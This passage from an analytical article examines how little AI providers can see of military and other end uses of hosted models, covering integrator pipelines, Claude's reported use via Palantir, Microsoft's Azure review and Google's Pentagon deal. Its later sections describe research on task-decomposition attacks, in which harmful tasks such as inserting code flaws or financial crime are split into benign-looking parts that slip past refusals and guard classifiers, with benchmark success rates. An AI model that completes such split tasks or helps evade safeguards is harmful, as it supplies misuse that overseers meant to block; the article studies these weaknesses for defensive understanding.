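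In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators should judge military AI by what it does. They propose extra scrutiny for any system that meets two criteria: it relies on AI methods with risks such as misidentifying targets, and its AI contributes with some degree of autonomy to decisions or advice about lethal force. A human's presence would not exempt the system. A hosted model that ranks targets could meet both criteria without being part of an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

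### What the other safeguards add

Besides cloud-only deployment, OpenAI cites its safety stack, its security-cleared staff and its contract with the Pentagon as safeguards. It says that running its own classifiers will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its red lines.

Field's source disputed this, saying a classifier could not confirm whether a human had reviewed a model's decision to attack before the strike. As with the ship table, the request may look the same whether an officer will study the answer for an hour or a program will act on it at once. The customer's software could report that an officer had approved the target, but the classifier could not verify this.

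The classifiers could still catch some violations. For example, a classifier might flag a request that included instructions to fire without waiting for approval, and OpenAI could block the answer. That only helps if OpenAI is free to refuse, which the parties' accounts leave unclear. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. But a letter from Senator Warren's office describes a Pentagon memo of 9 January 2026 that limited contracts to companies offering their models for "any lawful use" without usage policy constraints. Field's source said that OpenAI's classifiers would not be allowed to block an action that the government considered legal. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the fight over contract wording to the belief that "all legal use" terms would make it unlawful to design a safety stack to refuse legal and otherwise safe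 requests.

Contract documents released in September 2026 do not settle the question. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document that called for national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the wording. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, but later said it was not the final version. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with OpenAI.

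Cleared staff might learn things that a classifier can't detect. According to The Intercept, the amendment of 27 February lets OpenAI's engineers work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. An engineer there could see whether officers study a target list before approving it. But the engineers' stated job is to help the government use the system, and the government redacted the whole section on "System Oversight". Transformer reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company does not get to make operational decisions. An engineer who saw a violation could tell OpenAI, which could end the contract, but neither has a publicly documented power to stop a strike.

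### The gun turret of January 2025

A year before the Pentagon agreement, a developer known online as STS 3D had shown that a gun could respond to a hosted model. The developer connected a motorised mount holding a rifle to OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets software hold spoken conversations with a model on OpenAI's servers. In a video, the developer told the system where an attack was coming from, and the mount turned and fired. Futurism reported in January 2025 that OpenAI had cut off the developer.

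The model turned speech into instructions, which the developer's own software and motors carried out. Because the model never ran on the gun, a rule that kept it in the cloud would have allowed this setup. The mount was stationary and had a working connection, so it avoided the problems a drone would face under jamming, and it could wait a moment for each answer.

The turret was probably not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, because a person told it when to act and roughly where to aim. It is better evidence that a distant program's output can move a physical machine. The gun needed only a connection and software to turn the output into movement.

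The case became widely known because videos of the turret spread on social media. OpenAI told Futurism that it had identified the violation itself and told the developer to stop before the outlet asked. OpenAI did not say in its statement whether it had noticed the API traffic or seen the videos, so we can't tell from this case how well it detects such uses from requests alone. A developer who posts his work publicly is also much easier to catch than one who keeps it private.

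OpenAI's policies prohibited using its services to develop or use weapons, and because it hosted the model, it could enforce them by withdrawing access. But the developer kept the rifle, the mount and his own software, and could in principle have connected them to another model.

### Which functions the rule excludes

The table compares the functions assuming the hosted model itself never runs on the weapon. The delays are order-of-magnitude estimates.

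| Function | Delay it tolerates | If the connection fails | Effect of a cloud-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Fractions of a second | The weapon must steer itself | Largely excludes the hosted model |
| Target selection in flight | Seconds or less | The weapon must choose alone or stop | Excludes it under jamming; may allow it on a reliable link |
| Swarm tasking | Seconds to minutes | Drones follow their last orders | Allows initial orders; limits later changes |
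| Target lists drawn up before launch | Minutes to days | The list remains usable until it goes out of date | Allows it |
| Mission planning | Minutes to days | The finished plan remains usable | Allows it |
| Writing the weapon's software | Days or more | The installed program keeps running | Allows it |

Cloud-only access keeps OpenAI's models out of the last moments of an attack by a fast or jammed weapon. For a drone on a contested front line, this restriction may cover every decision the drone makes after losing contact. Cloud-only access does not keep a model out of the earlier choice of targets, which the US military has reportedly already used Claude to help with in Iran. It excludes very little for a fixed gun with a dependable connection, like the turret, so any protection has to come from the contract, the safety stack or the people who operate the gun.

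## What providers know once outputs pass through another organisation's systems

A provider often sells its model to an integrator rather than to the people who will act on the outputs. The integrator's software then generates the requests and determines what happens to the answers. If the provider hosts the model, it still receives every request, but what it can learn about end use depends on what the software includes in them.

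### How the purpose drops out

Suppose a coastguard buys a ship-monitoring program from an integrator. An officer deciding whether to board a freighter opens the ship's file and clicks "summarise". The program sends the model a fixed instruction to summarise the attached port records and rate how unusual the voyage looks from 0 to 20. The provider receives that instruction, the records and the integrator's account details, but not the officer's question about whether to board.

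The model rates the voyage 15. A second program throws away the summary, keeps the number and adds it to a score out of 80, which it has calculated from radar tracks, ownership files and past inspections. The freighter has 58 points from those sources:

58 + 15 = 73

The coastguard boards every ship that scores above 70, so it sends a boat to the freighter. If the model had rated the voyage 5, the total would have been 63 and the coastguard wouldn't have sent one. But if the freighter had already had 75 points from the other sources, the model's rating would have made no difference. The provider can't tell whether its output changed the decision, because that depends on numbers in another organisation's database. As with the ship table, it also can't tell a coastguard from a navy choosing a target if both use the same program.

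Pipeline laundering is the loss or concealment of an output's end use as the output passes through intermediate systems like these. Sometimes it is deliberate, as the word "laundering" suggests. A customer who knows that a provider forbids some use might send its requests through a harmless-looking product to hide their purpose. In the coastguard's case, however, nobody hid anything. The integrator wrote one short instruction because it suited all of its customers. Context can be lost without anyone intending it, so accidental loss is probably far more common than concealment.

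If an integrator has merely left out the purpose, a provider could make stating it a condition of sale. But a customer that is hiding its purpose would meet that condition by stating a false one. Military customers often tell the provider openly that they won't describe an operation because it is classified.

The best-documented chain of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone images. In the same program, a user can select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Users reach language models through a separate layer, Palantir's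 Artificial Intelligence Platform, where they can question documents they have uploaded, work with assistants that draw on the organisation's own data, and build functions that call a model. When CSIS described these language functions, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had begun, they still ran on Claude, and it was unclear which other models, if any, Maven would offer.

Accounts differ on how much the language model contributes. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports from conversations at Palantir that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of a customised application. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps people operate Maven's other modules, and argues that it does not recommend targets directly. CSIS cites an unnamed official who said that language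 models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. These accounts are compatible, because a component can be a small part of the software and still speed up the work people do with it.

### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the Pentagon had used the national security version of Claude through partner platforms since March 2025. The partners had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Defence contractors also sold the government products that contained Claude or that they had made with its help. Anthropic could not read the prompts, so it relied on promises from companies one or more steps away from the people using the outputs.

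The evidence that the military used Claude in a particular operation is weaker. In early January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported on 13 February, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude in the raid through Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). Two unnamed sources told Axios that the military used Claude during the operation and not just to prepare for it, but Axios could not confirm what Claude did or whether Palantir was involved (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Albergotti wrote that Claude appeared on the screens of officials who were monitoring the raid, but judged that it played no meaningful role. Anthropic declined to say whether anyone had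 used Claude in any specific operation.

The two sides also dispute what Anthropic tried to find out. A senior Defense Department official told Albergotti that someone from Anthropic had discussed the raid with a Palantir executive during a regular check-in between the companies. The official said the executive came away thinking that Anthropic disapproved, and reported the conversation to the Pentagon. Anthropic called this account false. It said it had not discussed any specific operation with the Pentagon, or anything beyond routine technical matters with Palantir.

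The government later put some of its version on the record. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, said on a podcast that Anthropic had asked Palantir about the raid (Fortune, 2026). In a court declaration, he described a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) reports that at the hearing on 30 July, a government lawyer said the executive had questioned whether the use was proper, but would not give the wording in public. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the administrative record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, about morality or law, or about something else. Michael had identified no step by Anthropic to stop the use. Neither side disputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon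 that the company had no objection to the use.

Both accounts suggest that Anthropic could not see for itself how its model was being used. If an executive did ask Palantir, Anthropic presumably could not get the answer from its own systems. If nobody asked, Anthropic had no evident way to learn of the use before journalists reported it. The government's account is more discouraging for other providers, because in it Palantir treated a question about end use as a threat and passed it on to the customer.

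A source told Axios in February that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its usage policy. That confidence must have rested largely on what its partners and the Pentagon told it. Anthropic may have wanted more direct information. According to Michael's declaration, its leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic would then have learned the purpose of the use, but only when the Pentagon itself recognised that the use crossed the line. Michael cited the proposal as evidence that Anthropic wanted to approve operations, but the court found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

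The reports about Iran also mix named and unnamed sources. US and Israeli strikes began on 28 February, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* has a tamer description from Pentagon officials, who said Claude summarised dense reports, organised logistics data and helped to find gaps in supply chains.

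The same request could be described as summarising documents or as helping to identify a target. An analyst might ask a model to summarise 40 reports about a building, and a commander might read the summary and order a strike on the building. A provider that could read the request would see the summary but not the order.

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). He also said the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. These statements are in tension because Anthropic could not see whether a human decided on this target, or how carefully. Amodei was presumably relying on Pentagon policy, which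 Defense One says requires humans to select all targets.

Anthropic may have been unable to see the cause of the strike in any case. Defense One cites a New York Times report on the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, which found that the school building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. The building was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. If Claude did handle data about the site, its prompts would probably have described a military building, because the database did. Even a provider that could read every prompt would have had little reason to object.

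### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft ran the servers itself and still took months to find out how a customer was using them. It sells storage and AI services, including translation, to Israel's Ministry of Defense through its Azure cloud. After employees and journalists raised concerns about Gaza, Microsoft (2025) published the results in May of an internal review and additional fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service.

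Microsoft said in the same statement that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices, and that it had no view of the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. It added that militaries typically use their own software, or software from defence companies, for surveillance and operations. So the review's finding of "no evidence" applied only to the systems Microsoft could examine, and the harmful uses that people were asking about would mostly have happened elsewhere.

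Microsoft did know the purpose of one set of requests. In the weeks after the attacks of 7 October 2023, it gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and denying others. Because this help went beyond the ordinary commercial contract, the government had to ask for it, and Microsoft could judge each request before providing help.

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a much more specific allegation. According to Capital Brief's summary, they alleged that Israel's military had intercepted millions of Palestinians' phone calls, stored them on Azure and used the data to select bombing targets in Gaza. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants.

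In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), Microsoft's president told employees on 25 September that the company had never read the ministry's content, because it had promised its customers privacy. It had instead studied its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages. So far, it had found evidence there that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported "elements" of The Guardian's reporting. Microsoft therefore disabled specified subscriptions that served a unit within the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

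Microsoft confirmed that its records supported parts of the story, but not that anyone used the calls to choose bombing targets. That claim still depends on the journalists' sources. Smith acknowledged that some of those sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

Microsoft went from finding no violation to cutting off services in four months, without reading any of the customer's files. The main change was that outsiders had told it what to look for. A storage bill shows how much data a customer keeps, but not whether the data is payroll records or a population's phone calls. Microsoft could treat that kind of bill as evidence once The Guardian's sources had said what the files were and which unit kept them.

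Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft could in principle have looked at the data, and it could switch the services off. This control is an advantage of hosting, and it reportedly affected a large surveillance system. But a customer whose access is revoked keeps any transcripts or target lists it has already copied to its own machines. Outside pressure also doesn't always produce an inquiry. The digital rights group EFF says neither Google nor Amazon gave a substantive reply when it asked how they were keeping their human rights promises.

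### Google's agreement and the contract records

Microsoft could act because its terms of service let it cut off a customer for mass surveillance. Google has reportedly agreed to terms that give it less control. In late April 2026 The Information reported that the Pentagon could use Google's models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that the report cited one person familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites an unnamed source who confirmed an "all lawful use" agreement. The Pentagon then confirmed that a deal existed by naming Google among the companies whose AI it would deploy on classified networks. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting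 force"* quotes the official announcement as allowing "lawful operational use". The contract's exact wording is known only from The Information's report.

eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reproduces the two clauses that matter most. In the first, the parties agree that Google's system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", spying on Americans en masse or running autonomous weapons, which includes choosing their targets, unless people suitably oversee and control it. The second denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". According to Axios, The Information also reported that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

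If that wording is accurate, Google could learn that a program was selecting targets without human review and still have no right to block it, provided the use was lawful. "Should not" also reads more like advice than a prohibition. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The second clause covers operational decisions, so it may not prevent Google from ending the contract, but that would be a drastic response to a single use.

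A Google spokesperson defended the deal in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, citing API access and work such as logistics, translation and fleet maintenance. Google could not tell from API access whether a particular request was about maintaining lorries or attacking them, and API access would not restore the veto. Hundreds of Google employees had urged the company to refuse classified work. According to the Miami Herald, they warned in a letter that harmful uses might occur without their knowledge because the work is secret.

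Contract records that The Intercept published in September 2026 give a firmer view of what providers and the Pentagon tell each other. The more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, were obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. They cover prototype deals worth up to $200 million each that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, and some later amendments. One contract reflects OpenAI's classified deployment, but The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent documents. It reports that nothing released on Google or xAI has a section on system oversight like the redacted one in OpenAI's amendment. Little can be concluded from that difference while the other companies' classified agreements are missing.

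All four deals provide for information sharing. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies forecast risks, join tabletop exercises that simulate real situations, and brief the Pentagon on how their models perform. The contracts name intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems as areas where the companies will refine their models.

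A company that signed such a contract can hardly claim to be surprised by military use. It may know much about the customer's general aims that API logs don't show, but it can't tell from a briefing on Central Command's needs which output contributed to which strike. Anthropic had signed one of these contracts, and 11 months later its chief executive still could not say what Claude had done in Iran. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that such close collaboration casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on the Pentagon.

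The records also include the disputed request for models with "minimal refusal rates", which is part of the definition of "OpenAI Mission Models" in a document labelled P00003. OpenAI says it rejected this wording in a draft from the Pentagon, and the Pentagon says no active contract with the company contains it. The Intercept points out that it had asked only for final contracts and that none of the released documents was marked as a draft. OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 in a separate document signed on 6 February, though not necessarily this version. The government's lawyer promised to provide the correct one but gave no date. The text under the same heading is entirely blacked out in the contract of 27 February.

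According to OpenAI, the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses. Nobody has shown that OpenAI agreed to supply a model described that way. Axios reported in February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already given military users access without many of the safeguards that apply to ordinary users.

Weakening a model's refusals removes one of the few checks left when the model runs on servers the provider can't see. But the model can judge a request only from the information the integrator's software includes in it. Even a very cautious model would have no grounds to refuse a request to rate a freighter's voyage from 0 to 20.

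### Whether the provider should have a say

The US government does not see a provider's lack of control as a defect. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and wrote that the president and the American people should decide such matters, "not unelected tech executives". Michael told CBS News that beyond the existing law, "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". Hegseth's argument has some force, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the laws that bind the military. A company's executives answer to its owners, and they could impose views about war that no electorate has approved.

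The Pentagon also worries that AI safeguards could endanger troops. According to Fortune, Michael said that after the Venezuela raid he had asked himself what would happen if a guardrail or a refusal stopped the software during the next fight. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let any company object to individual uses. Albergotti compares AI companies with a fighter jet maker, which might warn that the aircraft becomes unreliable above a certain G-force but doesn't ask for a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it.

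Some critics of the AI companies share part of this view. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept it was worrying that corporations could make decisions in warfare, including decisions about guardrails, that are ultimately the state's obligation. But she was also worried by the request for minimal refusals, which she took to mean few or no safeguards.

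Anthropic accepted more of the government's argument than Hegseth's statement suggests. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He claimed that the technology could not safely handle some uses, and that Anthropic could decline to sell Claude for those. This is closer to the jet maker's warning than Albergotti allows, although Anthropic wanted its warning written into the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the Pentagon was free to choose a different vendor but had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public.

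The government's case is weaker here because elected authorities can only supervise uses they know about. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that details of the military's AI use, including whether that use follows the laws of war, are often hidden from Congress and the public. Because many of the systems are proprietary, the Pentagon may lack the data to monitor them properly. It has also cut back on testing major weapons systems and assessing the risk of civilian harm. When there is a long chain of contractors, the responsible officials can therefore know little more about how an output was used than the company that produced it.

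## How harmful tasks are built from harmless-looking requests

The coastguard's integrator left the purpose out of its requests without meaning to hide anything. Someone who expects a refusal can hide the purpose deliberately by splitting the task into smaller requests and combining the answers elsewhere, which is called task decomposition. A provider that hosts the model, keeps every log and refuses every openly harmful request may still supply most of what the task needs.

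### Harm that lies in the combination

Suppose a harmful task needs three things, A, B and C. A hosted model refuses requests for the whole task but answers requests for each part, because engineers routinely ask for A, students for B and small firms for C. Someone could ask for each part on a different day and combine the answers in a notebook that the provider never sees. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example: someone building a robot might get help by asking separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, without mentioning the robot.

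As with the ship table, the provider must treat honest and dishonest customers alike when their requests look the same. It could do better if it knew that one person had asked for all three parts. But an attacker may spread the parts across identities that the provider can't connect, as *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out.

Splitting a task can also help when one part is openly harmful. If that part is easy and the others are difficult but harmless, a person can use the best hosted model for the difficult parts and do the harmful part by hand or with a weaker model that doesn't refuse. The weaker model can be an open-weight one running on the person's own computer, where no provider's location rule applies.

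### A capable model paired with an unrestricted one

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave an early demonstration that harmful tasks can be built from harmless-looking requests in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They assumed an attacker has access to a frontier model, which is highly capable but refuses harmful requests, and a weak model, which will attempt harmful tasks but often fails. The frontier model does only harmless work, so the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals).

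The largest test concerned programs that do a useful job but contain a deliberate security flaw. It used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, for 300 cases. The frontier model did the hard, harmless part by writing a sound program, and the weak model did the easy, harmful part by adding the flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, and Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, together succeeded in 128 of the 300 cases (42.7%).

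When the researchers asked each model for the flawed program in a single prompt, Llama succeeded in 2.0% of cases and Opus in none. Opus nearly always refused, while Llama usually tried and failed. To test whether splitting the task makes it easier no matter which model does the work, the researchers also gave Llama both parts, and it succeeded in 3.3% of cases. Most of the pair's success must therefore have come from Opus's contribution, which was the sort of program it would write for any customer.

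This was the largest gain among the 15 pairs tested. Llama 2 13B, a smaller version, reached only 4.0% with Opus's help. Mixtral 8x7B, another open-weight model, succeeded in 25.3% of cases alone and 31.3% with Opus. Access to a hosted model therefore helped some attackers much more than others, depending on what their own model could do.

The grading is the weakest part of the experiment. OpenAI's GPT-4 decided whether each program worked and contained the flaw, because expert review of 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Some of the researchers struggled to judge the programs without a model's help. The researchers argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for grading errors to explain. This argument is persuasive about whether the effect exists, but less so about its size. A grader that overrates polished code would favour the pair, since Opus had written most of the code.

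Automated graders can miss serious errors. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) planted realistic mistakes in technical chemistry answers. A grader that counted keywords lowered its score for 10.5% of the mistakes, and a more careful model-based grader did so for 50.9%. These rates may not apply to code, but they suggest that many answers graded as successes would fail in practice.

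Two other results make it less likely that the 2024 finding was an artifact of the grader. Jones and colleagues also paired two image generators to produce explicit pictures, and labelled the results themselves without knowing which system had made each one. For scenes in unrealistic settings, the pair succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 2% for the better generator alone. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested coding agents by running an attack against each finished program, so no model had to judge whether the flaw was real. The researchers divided the task of introducing a flaw into three routine engineering assignments. Nine agents produced exploitable programs in 53% to 86% of 199 cases and refused only twice. When the researchers asked four of those agents for the flaw directly, the rate was 0% to 20.4%.

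### Measuring what the user learns

Safety tests usually check whether a model has produced a forbidden output, so they find nothing wrong when each output is permitted. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring what the user has learned instead. It distinguishes a "security adversary", who tries to force a model to produce a particular forbidden text, from an "inferential adversary", who wants to work out a forbidden answer, whether or not the model states it.

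Their measure, impermissible information leakage, compares how strongly the adversary believes the correct answer before and after questioning the model. If p₀ is the probability the adversary gives to that answer beforehand and p₁ is the probability afterwards, then:

leakage = p₁ × ln(p₁ / p₀)

Take a dangerous question with four possible answers. Someone who knows nothing about it gives the correct one a probability of 0.25. Suppose the reply to A raises this to 0.30, the reply to B raises it to 0.50, and the reply to C raises it to 0.90. Measured from the start each time, the leakage is:

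- after A: 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.25) ≈ 0.05
- after A and B: 0.50 × ln(0.50 / 0.25) ≈ 0.35
- after A, B and C: 0.90 × ln(0.90 / 0.25) ≈ 1.15

A filter that checks for the forbidden answer would pass all three replies, although the adversary is now nearly certain of it. The logarithm alone would measure the proportional change in belief. Multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to changes that leave the adversary confident, because someone who still gives the answer less than a 1% chance has learned little that they can use. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the leakage is about 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

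The adversary in the experiment was a small language model, and its beliefs were the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. It sent its questions to a larger model protected by filters. With Mistral 7B as the adversary, splitting the biology questions produced an average leakage of 0.95, against 0.43 for an automated jailbreak method called PAIR. Splitting triggered the filters 0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15 for PAIR. On chemistry, splitting gave the same adversary an advantage so small that it could be due to chance, but a second adversary did clearly better by splitting in both subjects.

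Glukhov and colleagues then asked how to guarantee that leakage stays below some limit, ε. One method is to return the model's real answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise. To keep the expected leakage from one question within the limit, the provider sets t to ε divided by the largest leakage any question could cause, capped at 1. If the worst question could leak 2 units and the limit is 0.5, t is 0.25. An honest user whose question goes through the same mechanism gets a real answer a quarter of the time, and so on average gets a quarter of the model's usefulness.

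The more questions an attacker can ask, the fewer real answers honest users get. In the simplest case, where the answers don't depend on one another, the total leakage is at most the sum of the limits for each question. To keep the total for ten questions within 0.5, the provider must limit each one to 0.05. That makes t equal to 0.025, so an honest user gets one real answer in 40 attempts.

A cleverer mechanism could do better than random silence, but every mechanism with such a guarantee provably limits what honest users can learn. The loss is greatest when the honest question closely resembles the dangerous one, so a toxicologist would probably lose far more than a historian. The proof covers only mechanisms that consider nothing beyond the question and the model's draft answer. It doesn't rule out giving fuller answers to customers whose identity and purpose the provider has checked,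 although the provider then relies on those checks being right.

### Results for newer models

A test of splitting is only informative if the strong model refuses the task and the weak model can't do it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that earlier tests often failed on one count or the other. Two versions of Claude, for example, answered more than 99.9% of the questions in the collection from which Glukhov's team had drawn theirs. (That team had used only questions that a safety filter flagged.)

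Brown and colleagues therefore built a harder set. They generated 4,800 questions and kept those that several capable models answered the same way, safety-trained models refused, and weak models usually got wrong. Only 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity. Their measure, misuse uplift, is the attacker's success rate with the strong model's help minus the weak model's success rate without it.

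OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused almost all of them. A weak model answered 45.3% correctly by splitting each question into parts, putting the parts to GPT-5 and combining the replies. An improved version of this method reached 50.6%, while the best jailbreak tested reached 18.7%. Comparing these scores with 1.3% makes the gain look larger than it is, since a refusal scores worse than a random guess on a multiple-choice test. Uplift avoids this problem because it is measured against the weak model's own score, which was close to chance.

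Splitting questions into parts made less difference for models that refused less. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 77.7% correctly when asked directly and about 82% when the questions were split. On questions that a model was willing to answer directly, splitting made the results worse. Splitting therefore helps an attacker get around refusals, but with some loss of accuracy. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts, so its safeguards still blocked many of them.

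*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests actions rather than knowledge. Its benchmark, DecompBench, gives agents 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with a database, a code repository, file storage and a messaging system. Nearly half the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. A language model split the tasks into 1,522 parts, about six per task. Given each part on its own, three guard models, a type of safety classifier, labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the parts benign.

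Even so, if the guards flag 3% of parts at random and each task has six parts, about 17% of tasks (1 − 0.97⁶) will have at least one flagged part. A provider that blocked every flagged part would interrupt those tasks, though the attacker could reword the part and try again.

The researchers gave the agents each task either whole or one part at a time. When they split a task, they cleared the agent's conversation history between parts, so the agent could carry work forward only through the files and records it had changed. The percentages in the table are out of the 253 tasks.

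| Agent | Refused the whole task | Refused at least one part | Completed the task when given it whole | Completed the task in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
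| Qwen3-Coder-30B (open-weight) | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are the most capable closed models in the table, although neither is its maker's newest. They completed fewer split tasks than their makers' small models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and they refused parts of tasks more often than the other agents. But refusals explain only about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and a quarter of Opus 5's. After reading the records, the researchers blamed much of the rest on overthinking.

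DecompBench counted every failure without an explicit refusal as a lack of capability, which may understate what safety training achieved. In Steinberg and Gal's tests, OpenAI's coding agents often wrote a secure program when asked directly for a flaw. If an agent did something similar in DecompBench without saying so, the benchmark would have counted it as incapable.

DecompBench's grading is stronger than the 2024 experiment's. About three quarters of its checks used fixed rules, such as whether a database contained a particular row. A model graded the rest, and its judgments matched one researcher's on 91% of a sample.

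To show that the benchmark's tasks were difficult, Kothamasu and colleagues gave them whole to a small model whose refusals had been removed. The model completed none of the tasks, though it didn't refuse any. They didn't give it the separate parts, so this test can't show how much a hosted model adds for an attacker who is already willing to split the task. The open-weight results suggest that it sometimes adds little. GLM-5.3 completed more split tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and an attacker can run it without a provider monitoring its use. Keeping a model on a server protects against this kind of misuse only to the extent that the model does the parts better than others available to the attacker.

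### Why the model misses the connection

An obvious explanation for these results is that the model can't see the other parts. Isak and Dressman (2026) tested this in *Magnet* by changing only how they delivered the parts. Across nine models and two harmful aims, the average success rate was 18.7% when all the parts were in one prompt, 26% when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a fresh agent. Success meant that a model judge found at least half the components on a checklist in the combined results. However, separation made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

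A model that sees every request in a sequence can still treat each one as routine and miss the harmful task they add up to. When Steinberg and Gal let coding agents remember all three assignments, GPT-5.3's rate of exploitable programs fell by 22.6 percentage points, the largest drop of any agent. GPT-5.4's rate fell by only 2 points, to 59.8%, and the rates for the Gemini and Kimi agents hardly changed.

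Partial refusals may not do much to prevent misuse. Liao and colleagues split 600 harmful aims into five questions each and changed only the model that answered them. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the questions, but a panel of model judges often considered its combined answers useful for the original aim. DeepSeek's chat model refused 11% outright, more than any other model in the test, and its combined answers tended to be less harmful.

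Within two families of open-weight models, the larger versions tended to give more useful parts. Liao and colleagues explain this with a theorem about how closely a model reproduces the patterns in its training data:

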